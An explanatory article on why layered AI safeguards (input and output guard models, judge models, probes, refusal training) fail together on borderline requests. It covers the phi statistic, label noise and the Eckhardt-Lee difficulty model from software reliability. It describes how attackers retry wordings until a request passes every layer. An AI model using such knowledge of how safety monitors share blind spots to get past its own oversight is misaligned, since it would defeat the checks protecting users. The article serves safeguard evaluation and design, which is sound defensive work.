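# Correlated errors of AI safeguards on ambiguous and borderline requests

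## Layered safeguards and the assumption that they fail separately

Developers of large language models usually combine several protections against harmful use, training the model to refuse some requests and adding components that check its inputs and outputs. Each component that can stop a harmful request or response is a safeguard, or layer, and the safeguards working on the same request form a stack. Every layer has gaps, and a second layer can cover some of the gaps in the first. How much it covers depends on how often both fail on the same requests. If they do so more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated, and the stack protects less well than separate tests of its layers would suggest.

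### From request to answer

A request to a chat service may meet its first safeguard before it reaches the language model. The simplest kind is a rule list, a set of fixed text patterns that either match the request or don't. Developers can also train a guard model on labelled examples to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. If neither stops the request, it goes to the main model, whose refusal training is another safeguard. Some developers also attach a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the main model's internal activations whether the request is harmful.

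Before the user receives the main model's answer, another guard model can check it. A judge model, which is a general-purpose language model that the developer has prompted to give a safety verdict, can also check it. If there is a human reviewer, they check last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks with an advisory panel from 30 countries, notes that human oversight is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users, and that reviewers tend to trust AI systems more than they should.

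A safeguard can stop a request without refusing it outright. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that reroute the biology questions they flag from the company's Fable 5 model to a less capable one. In other stacks, a layer can return a verdict of "review", which is meant to send the case to a person. That verdict counts as a catch only if someone is available to review the case.

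When any one layer can stop a request, a request that should be stopped gets through only if every layer misses it, but an acceptable request is falsely refused if even one layer stops it. Two layers that each wrongly stop 2% of acceptable requests will together wrongly stop 2% if their mistakes always fall on the same requests, and 4% if their mistakes never coincide. Overlapping mistakes therefore make false refusals rarer and misses more common.

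When layers run in sequence, it is also hard to tell from logs what each one contributes. If a guard model blocks a request, the main model never receives it, so the logs don't show what the main model would have done. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separated the two contributions for one guard model placed in front of other models, with 100 prompts in each condition. In one condition, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the main model refused 34 of the rest. In another, the guard blocked 98 and the main model refused 1. The main model refused fewer prompts in the second condition because only two reached it, not because it had become more permissive. Measuring how often two layers err together therefore requires running both on every test request, including those the first layer blocks.

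### The multiplication argument

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of the requests they should stop. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first layer lets 100 through. The second misses 10% of those 100, so 10 get past both. The joint miss rate, which is the share of requests that should be stopped but that every layer misses, is therefore 1%.

The same rule applies to longer stacks of safeguards. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example of three layers that stop 60%, 70% and 50% of one kind of harmful request. The first alone lets 40% through, and all three together let through 6%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is then one in ten billion.

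People who build stacks rarely state this reasoning, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe. Written out, it has a soft spot. The second layer's 10% comes from a test on all 1,000 requests, but the argument applies it to the 100 that the first layer has already missed, and those 100 are not a random sample. The step is valid only if

$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}) = P(\text{second misses}).$$

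Independence means that the second layer does no worse on the first layer's misses than on everything else. Independence is about how safeguards fail, so two safeguards can come from different companies and work in quite different ways without being independent, though such differences may make independence more plausible. Dung and Mai describe the opposite extreme. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, the whole set still fails 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

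Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran this check on safeguards for AI agents, which can act through software tools as well as answer questions. The test set included 560 proposed actions that the safeguards should have blocked. A rule list missed 13.4% of them and a judge model missed 10.5%. If the two failed independently, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and in the test both missed 1.3%. The rule list missed 7 of the 59 actions that the judge missed, or 12%, close to its 13.4% miss rate on all 560.

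A second judge model also missed 59 of the 560 actions. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would be expected to both miss 1.1% of the actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. Each judge missed 49% of the actions that the other had missed, compared with 10.5% of all 560.

These figures count an escalation to a human as a catch, and the actions came from authored test sets, not from the logs of a working service. The good result for the rule list is also based on only seven shared misses. Yang tested whether there were enough data to establish independence for pairs of that kind and concluded that there were not. The data support only the weaker claim that no association was found.

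### Phi and the joint miss rate

The phi coefficient measures how far a pair of layers departs from independence. For each request that should be stopped, a layer scores 1 if it misses the request and 0 if it catches it. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two layers' scores. It is 0 when there is no association and positive when the misses coincide more often than they would by chance.

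The average of each column is that layer's miss rate, $p_1$ or $p_2$, and the standard deviation of a column with average $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the covariance of the two columns is the joint miss rate minus $p_1p_2$. Rearranging gives an exact identity:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

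The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently, and the second corrects for overlap in their misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09 × phi. The middle row below uses a phi of 0.43, the median Yang found across six pairs of judge models when escalations counted as misses.

| Phi | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on the first layer's misses | Joint misses per 100,000 requests that should be stopped |
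|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.43 | about 4.9% | about 49% | about 4,900 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10,000 |

A phi of 0.43 multiplies the joint miss rate nearly fivefold, because $p_1p_2$ is tiny when both layers are fairly good and even a modest correction is large by comparison. The second layer in the middle row still removes about half of what the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed show more generally that a second layer reduces misses by $p_1$ times the probability that it catches a request the first has missed, which is above zero whenever it catches anything new. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) claim only that if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed. That claim can hold even when failures are considerably correlated, although $p_1p_2$ then underestimates the joint miss rate.

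Phi can reach 1 only if the two layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, phi can be at most about 0.46. At that value, the worse layer misses everything the better one misses, so the joint miss rate is the full 5%. A reader could mistake 0.46 for about half of the possible overlap, so Yang reports phi alongside its maximum possible value.

The identity also covers only two layers and assumes both receive the same input. A layer that rewrites or adds to the request changes what the next layer has to classify. For three or more layers, the joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, multiplied by the second's miss rate on what the first missed, then by the third's on what both missed, and so on. Pairwise phis do not determine the factors from the third onward.

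### Requests that nobody shaped to get through

Phi describes a pair of layers on a particular population of requests, so it matters where the requests come from. When the safeguards miss a request, the failure is deliberate if someone shaped the request to get past them, for example by trying one wording after another until something worked, and incidental otherwise.

Incidental failures are a particular worry with borderline requests. These are requests on which informed people applying the same policy disagree, or whose harmfulness depends on facts the text does not give. A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller amounts to an overdose. A security student asks how a publicly documented software flaw works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone asking about the weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological threats, where the answer could serve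 teaching and defence or could inform an attacker. (With disputed cases like these, it is not even obvious what should count as an error.)

Whether a failure is incidental depends on how the request came about, not on the asker's motives. If someone with bad intentions simply asks and gets an answer, that failure is incidental too. The wording of a request doesn't always show which kind of failure it is either, since, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

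Attackers are a powerful cause of joint failure because they keep trying requests until one gets past every layer. If two layers fail independently on ordinary requests, with a joint miss rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts, each drawn independently from those requests, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both. A real attacker learns from each attempt and should do better. The requests that get through have been selected for defeating both layers at once, so the 1% average is a poor guide to how the layers handle them.

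Without an attacker, this selection disappears, but multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is still valid only if nothing else links their errors. Several other links need no attacker. Some requests are hard for almost any safeguard, and two guard models may have learned from the same labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier probably cannot either.

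Yang's measurements involved no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. One pair of safeguards still missed together about as often as independence predicts, while another clearly did not, so the absence of an attacker cannot explain the difference. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, also measured overlap without an attacker and found that 15 of 21 pairs formed from seven guard models and other monitors missed together more often than independence predicts.

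Karne also compared each monitor's flags with the main model's refusals. If the two failed independently, a monitor would catch the same share of harmful requests whether or not the main model refused them. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The guard model with the widest gap flagged 26% of the requests that the main model refused and 4% of those it answered. Its average catch rate would therefore overstate its protection on the requests that the main model answered, where it was the only remaining safeguard.

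Karne's requests were harmful prompts from published benchmarks, in versions with varied wording, and most were not ambiguous in the way the nurse's question is. The results show that safeguards can fail together without an attacker. They do not measure phi on the ordinary borderline requests that a chat service receives, and a developer would need that figure before deciding how much to rely on a second safeguard.

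A safety assessment can underestimate risk if it assumes that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, multiplying the rates implies that one harmful request in a hundred gets through, when the true figure may be one in twenty. Each further layer can widen this gap. Shared failures also make an extra layer less useful without a matching drop in the number of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. In the simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, guards on input and output together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

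Correlation between failures also affects which safeguard is worth improving. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different cases from the others over one that fails less often but in the same cases. In a small example from Yang's data, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when it was tested alone, counting escalations as misses. But adding the improved list to any stack of three judge models caught no more harmful actions than adding the old list, because the judges already caught all the additional actions that the new rules caught.

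## Deciding what counts as an error when the right answer is disputed

Phi measures how strongly two safeguards' errors are correlated. An error is a mismatch between a safeguard's verdict and a label, which is the answer the evaluator treats as correct. A wrong label therefore makes the evaluator misscore both safeguards on the same request. This rarely matters for a request for help building a bomb, because nearly everyone would choose the same label. Labels are least reliable for borderline requests, so a correlation measured on those requests may come from the labels rather than the safeguards.

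Moderation logs give some idea of how often moderators applying the same rules reach opposite decisions. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.54% of the log.

In many of these disputes, humans were correcting crude software. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a ban on transgender topics. The paper's figures for how often this happened are hard to reconcile. Bots took part in 46% of disputed cases, yet 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. Depending on which figure is right, disputes among humans alone make up between 1% and 7% of the log. The communities, most of them political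 or controversial, had also chosen to publish their logs.

Cases that human moderators disputed were also hard for language models. The best of six models scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions and 0.51 on disputed ones, where guessing scores about 0.5. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in the log as correct. When two models both disagree with that action, they may both be wrong, or they may both have sided with the moderator who was overruled. Moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience, which is weak support for treating the last action as correct.

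### Why a request can lack a single right label

Sometimes the request leaves out the fact that would determine the right answer. The nurse's question about painkillers, for example, doesn't show who is asking. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a damaged lifting sling. If the user wants to lift something with the sling, the right response is a warning, but if it is for a lesson and will carry no load, the safeguard should allow the request.

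The right answer to a sensitive request often depends on its context. The dataset CASE-Bench pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 annotators judged each pairing. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which builds on that dataset, dropped the categories in which context did not significantly change the labels, and these were only four of the 45.

An evaluator can add the missing context to each request before labelling it. Without that context, the label reflects a rule for acting under uncertainty. For example, two safeguards might let through a question about painkillers from someone who intends harm. Scored by outcome, both missed a harmful request. But if the policy is to answer such questions when nothing in the text suggests harm, both acted correctly. Scoring by outcome suits an estimate of total harm, while scoring by the information the safeguards had suits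 a comparison between them.

Even when all the facts are known, a policy can permit more than one decision. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied more than 193,000 decisions that a model made on Reddit content. They gave an auditor model the content, the rules and the proposed decision, and asked it whether the decision followed from the rules and whether the opposite decision was also defensible. In a random sample, the auditor found 92.3% of the decisions defensible. In about 80% of the cases that human labels marked as missed violations, leaving the content up was defensible. A correlation study using those labels would count all of these defensible decisions as misses.

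Some of this ambiguity disappears when the rules are more complete. The auditor judged 37,286 decisions from one community three times, first with only the rules' headings, then with short descriptions added, and finally with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The share of decisions whose opposite was also defensible fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%. These figures depend on one auditor model. O'Herlihy and Català compared its ratings with people's on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66.

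Models also differ in how they interpret rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five judge models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. Many of the rules were vague, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

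A longer policy doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's full published specification for how its models should behave and asked them whether responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. The requests were designed to set one value against another, so agreement on ordinary traffic is probably higher.

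Their results also show how much the rule for labeling failures can affect the rate of joint failures. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed together 9.7% of the time when a response counted as a failure only if a majority of judges objected to it. For the same responses, the rate was 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

People may also disagree about harm itself. Li, Mire and colleagues (*PluriHarms*, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, using their own values. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so an evaluator can't predict much about a rating from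 those characteristics alone.

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes rather than real disputes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the model's response. Better instructions could prevent this mistake. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy neither allowed nor ruled out. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clarifying the policy in such cases, but acknowledge that this often means choosing between people's values.

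### How wrong labels create a correlation

Suppose two classifiers err independently, each on 5% of cases, and 4% of the labels in a 10,000-case benchmark are flipped at random. On those 400 cases, a correct verdict is scored as an error and an incorrect one as correct.

| | 9,600 cases with the right label | 400 cases with a flipped label | All 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors of each classifier | 480 | 380 | 860 (8.6%) |
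| Apparent errors of both together | 24 | 361 | 385 (3.85%) |

If the apparent errors were independent, both classifiers would err on 8.6% of 8.6% of cases, or 0.74%. The benchmark shows 3.85%, about five times as many. Phi is then

$$\phi = \frac{0.0385 - 0.0074}{0.086 \times 0.914} \approx 0.40,$$

although the true correlation is zero. In 361 of the 385 apparent joint errors, both classifiers were right.

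More generally, if a share $f$ of labels is flipped at random and the classifiers' true errors are independent, with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the covariance of their apparent errors is

$$f(1-f)(1-2p_1)(1-2p_2).$$

This is positive whenever both classifiers do better than chance, and the distortion is worse for more accurate classifiers. If each classifier errs on only 1% of cases, the same 4% of flipped labels gives a phi of about 0.79, because most of the apparent errors come from the flipped labels.

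Accurate image classifiers can appear to make errors because the benchmark's labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined errors on a difficult image benchmark and found that, for each of the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of the apparent errors were on images that two judge models considered mislabelled.

The table counts misses and false refusals together. For misses alone, the distortion can be much larger when harmful requests are rare. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, and 4% of all labels are again flipped. Then 960 harmful requests keep the right label, and 360 acceptable requests are mislabeled as harmful. Two independent safeguards with 5% error rates will both correctly allow about 325 of those 360, and the evaluator will count each as a joint miss. Phi for misses is then about 0.77. A sample of ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless,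 therefore needs especially careful labels.

Flipped labels in real datasets are unlikely to be random. *BabelSafe* (2026) compared model-generated safety labels with the judgments of individual annotators who could see the relevant rule. The labels matched the judgments 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time for responses written to fall near the policy's boundary. Some of the mismatches are annotators' mistakes, but a 4% error rate is not an extreme assumption for borderline material.

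### When the labels share the safeguards' mistakes

Labels can also hide a correlation. Suppose a language model labelled the 10,000 cases, and on 400 of them it followed a convention that the policy rejects, such as treating anything framed as fiction as harmless. Two safeguards follow the same convention, but each departs from the model's labels on 5% of cases, independently of the other. Against the model's labels, each safeguard errs on 5% of cases, both err on 0.25%, and phi, the correlation between their errors, is zero. Against the policy, each errs on 8.6%, both err on 3.85%, and phi is 0.40.

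The safeguards' verdicts could match those in the flipped-label example case by case. In both examples, two sets of labels differ on 400 cases, and phi is zero against one set and 0.40 against the other. No statistic calculated from the verdicts can show which set is right. Someone has to examine the disputed cases and decide what the policy requires.

Some developers use models to set labels. For *Protect* (2025), the developers of a set of guard models had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel their safety data, then checked samples of its changes themselves. This can remove many careless labels, but may replace them with labels that reflect the labelling model's own biases. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), for example, human annotators treated discussion of a risk as safe unless the response recommended or normalised the dangerous action, but automated judges systematically failed to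 make this distinction. If such a judge set the labels, two safeguards that wrongly blocked these discussions would both be scored as correct. Safeguards can also learn a labelling convention from their training labels.

Human labels don't remove this danger entirely. O'Herlihy and Català found that in about 6% of cases, the moderation model's decision matched the human label but the auditor found no support for that decision in the rules. They also warn that an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may be biased toward justifying that system's decisions.

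Correcting labels only where a safeguard disagrees with them leaves these shared mistakes in place. Two reviews have this limitation. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of a guard model reviewed 1,420 of its apparent failures and reclassified those they attributed to bad labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar audit of content that the developers' own system had flagged against the benchmark's label. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning, and report flip rates of 14.67% for the dataset BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. Unanimity is a demanding standard, but the auditors were responding to an argument for one side.

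### Choosing labels for borderline requests

Asking several people to label each request is the simplest protection against slips. If three annotators each independently choose the wrong label 4% of the time, their majority is wrong on about 0.5% of cases, and the false phi of 0.40 falls to about 0.07. Phi won't fall as far if the annotators all misread the same instruction. The number of ratings also rises quickly. Li and colleagues needed 15,000 for 150 prompts.

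An evaluator who keeps the individual votes can calculate phi under more than one labeling rule, for example by counting a request as harmful if a majority of annotators consider it harmful, and then if at least one does. If the two values are close, the dispute makes little difference to phi, but if they are far apart, the evaluator should report both. The evaluator should not pick one vote at random for each request, because when a minority vote is picked, two safeguards that agree with the majority will both appear to err, just as they do with flipped labels.

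Another approach is to record a set of acceptable verdicts for each request and count an error only when a safeguard's verdict falls outside it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that making raters pick one verdict loses information when they find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable. If people tend to pick "unsafe" in such cases and a judge model tends to pick "safe", they appear to disagree even though they would accept the same verdicts. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using sets of acceptable ratings.

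Accepting too many verdicts as correct can hide real errors. In O'Herlihy and Català's test of rule detail, the auditor accepted at least 97% of decisions even when it had only the rules' headings. Evaluators should therefore require a reason from the policy for each verdict they accept as correct.

The calculation of phi should also exclude requests for which every verdict is acceptable, because neither safeguard can err on them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 10 of those requests are missed by both, so phi is zero. Adding 1,000 requests on which no error is possible lowers each miss rate from 10% to 5%. If the errors were independent, the joint miss rate would now be 0.25%, but it is 0.5% (10 of 2,000). Phi therefore rises to about 0.05, even though the safeguards have not changed.

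Scoring disputed requests separately avoids forcing a label on them in the main result. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, for example, marks controversial prompts separately in its dataset. The main drawback is the small sample. Among 200 disputed requests that should be stopped, two independent safeguards that each miss 10% would be expected to share only two misses. The evaluator should use people's votes, not the safeguards' verdicts, to decide which requests are disputed, because removing requests on which the safeguards disagree would make the safeguards look more alike than they are.

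Experts can settle some disputes, especially those about what a policy means. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had two team members independently label each of 4,000 social media posts and a third resolve disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.813, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people on a small team who work closely together may share conventions that other experts don't, and expertise can't settle a disagreement about values.

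Experts' time is best spent checking two groups of cases without seeing the safeguards' verdicts. The first group is all the apparent joint errors. In the flipped-label example, checking these would reveal 361 bad labels among 385 cases. The second is a random sample of cases where both safeguards match the label. In the shared-convention example, 4% of those cases are hidden joint errors, so a sample of 250 would contain about ten.

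For most evaluations of borderline requests, it makes sense to have several people label every request under the full policy text, to report phi separately for settled and disputed requests, and to spend expert time on both groups. Models can help find doubtful labels, but a model related to the safeguards shouldn't make the final decision on them.

### Partial answers and escalation

Safeguards don't always produce a clear yes or no. A model might explain the general danger of a drug but leave out the dose, or ask why the user wants to know. Raters of the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues examined disagreed about such follow-up questions, because some thought the questions encouraged the user to continue with a harmful topic. The annotation instructions in *FalseReject* (2025) are more favourable to partial answers. Annotators judge whether a safe answer that clarifies the sensitive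 context would serve the user better than a blanket refusal, and they can reply "not sure".

It helps to check a partial answer for two errors separately. The answer is a miss if it gave the user anything the policy prohibits, and a false refusal if it withheld anything the policy entitles the user to. An answer that gives safety advice and withholds only the dangerous detail can then count as correct, while one that reveals that detail after a long warning is still a miss.

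Whether two safeguards appear to fail together can depend on how an evaluator scores escalations to a human. An escalation should count as a catch only if, in the actual service, a reviewer would stop the request before the answer goes out. When a request lacks a crucial fact, escalation or a clarifying question may also be an acceptable verdict.

When two safeguards escalate to the same reviewer, the evaluator should record the reviewer's decision as a separate layer. Crediting each safeguard with the errors the reviewer catches would count the same protection twice, and a reviewer's mistake would look like a failure of both safeguards.

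## Why hard cases make separate safeguards fail together

Two safeguards can share many errors even when the labels are perfect and different companies built the safeguards from different data. Some requests are harder to judge than others, and a request that one safeguard misses is more likely than average to be a hard one. Software engineers worked out the consequences of this in the 1980s, while trying to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program.

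### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should rarely be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results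 with those of a reference program.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so common teaching at one university doesn't explain them. Several programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made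 one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40. Multiplying the programs' failure rates would have given an estimate of about one in a million.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programs were small class assignments, that testing was inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a later study with six versions of flight-control software, Avizienis's group found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

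In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no sign that the flight-control study had tested for that. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, that had rejected independence too.

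Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about whether the failures were independent, but it is less clear how far their figures apply to other tasks. Bishop (1995) notes in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the interceptor task contains a lot of logic that hides a program's internal errors on most inputs and exposes them on a few. Errors in different programs then tend to appear on the same inputs, so the task may be close to a worst case for shared failures. Bishop also reports that a later project with a stricter process and more testing produced fewer shared faults.

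One of the critics' objections matters less for safeguards. They argued that joint failures are dangerous only if the programs produce similar wrong outputs, since differing outputs would reveal a problem in the vote. Two safeguards that both let a harmful request through have given the same wrong verdict, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Only 21 programs failed on any input, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs failed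 on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions in the specification. They typically calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Fewer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Voting cut the average number of failures here too, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

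### Difficulty and its variation

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separately written programs should be expected to fail together, a year before Knight and Leveson published their full results. Its three-step argument works just as well for safeguards that miss harmful requests.

Each request $x$ has a difficulty, $\theta(x)$, which is the share of all possible safeguards of a given kind that would miss it. For example, these safeguards might be all the guard models that a developer could have trained by a certain method.

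If we draw two safeguards independently from this population and give both the same request $x$, we can multiply their probabilities of missing it, so the probability that both miss is $\theta(x)^2$.

The last step is to average over all the requests that should be stopped. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

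The first term is what the multiplication argument predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all requests are equally difficult. Otherwise, two independently built safeguards will on average miss more requests together than multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected under independence, although neither coin influences the other. Seeing one coin land tails makes the 0.6 condition more likely, which raises the probability of tails for the other coin. In the same way, one safeguard's miss is evidence that the request is hard, which raises the probability that another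 safeguard will miss it too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes conditional from unconditional independence. The safeguards fail independently on a given request, but not on one drawn at random from the traffic. Keeping two development teams strictly apart can achieve conditional independence at best.

Safeguards' errors become correlated when difficulty varies across requests, even if the average difficulty is low. Two safeguards that each miss 40% of every type of request are independent, while two that almost never miss can be strongly correlated if their few misses fall on the same small set of requests. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and all the failures fall on about 1% of the inputs. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would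 bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs.

If both safeguards come from the same population and $p$ is its average miss rate, the model also gives a simple formula for the expected correlation:

$$\phi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

All these results are averages over the pairs that someone might have built. A particular pair's failures can overlap less than average, or not at all, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to a fair coin landing heads twice. The model gives a developer good reason to expect overlap, but the developer has to measure the actual pair to learn how much.

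### An example with clear and borderline requests

Suppose 10,000 requests should be stopped. Of these, 9,000 are clear cases, and each of two layers misses 1% of them. The other 1,000 are borderline, and each layer misses 40% of them. The layers err independently within each group.

| | 9,000 clear requests | 1,000 borderline requests | All 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by each layer | 90 | 400 | 490 (4.9%) |
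| Joint misses | about 1 | 160 | about 161 (1.6%) |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts that both layers will miss 4.9% of 4.9%, or 0.24%. The true figure is nearly seven times as high, and phi is

$$\phi = \frac{0.0161 - 0.0024}{0.049 \times 0.951} \approx 0.29.$$

Borderline requests make up 10% of the total but 82% of the first layer's misses. The second layer therefore receives a much harder set of requests than it was tested on, and it misses about a third of them instead of 4.9%.

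Within the borderline group, phi is zero, so multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the exact share of requests that both miss. That share is still 16%, so an evaluator who tests only borderline requests and finds no correlation has not shown that the stack handles them well.

Phi also depends on the mix of requests. With the same two layers, phi would be about 0.11 if 1% of the requests were borderline, 0.29 if 10% were, and 0.23 if half were. So a phi measured on a benchmark full of borderline requests can be too high or too low for ordinary traffic.

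Improving the layers can also raise phi. If the developers fix every miss on the clear requests and none on the borderline ones, each layer's miss rate falls from 4.9% to 4%, but the joint miss rate stays at 1.6% and phi rises to about 0.38. Popov and Littlewood (2004) discuss this possibility for programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Finding and fixing faults makes each version more reliable, but it can increase or reduce the remaining variation in difficulty.

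### When two methods find different requests hard

So far, both layers have come from the same population, so what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. If method A has the difficulty function $\theta_A$ and method B has $\theta_B$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

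The covariance replaces the variance and can be positive, zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is positive if requests that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and then both layers miss the same request less often than independent layers would.

Suppose again that each of two layers misses 40% of its hardest tenth of requests and 1% of the rest. If the hardest tenth is the same for both, both layers miss the same 1.6% of all requests. If the two tenths overlap only as much as they would by chance, the figure is 0.24%, and if they don't overlap at all, it is 0.09%. Each layer's own miss rate is 4.9% in all three cases, so testing the layers separately can't distinguish these cases.

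*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives real figures for how difficult faults in railway signalling software were to find by two methods. The data came from 27 students who read code and 36 who ran tests. There were two programs, each with eight planted faults. Each student either caught a fault or missed it, which is close to the situation of two safeguards.

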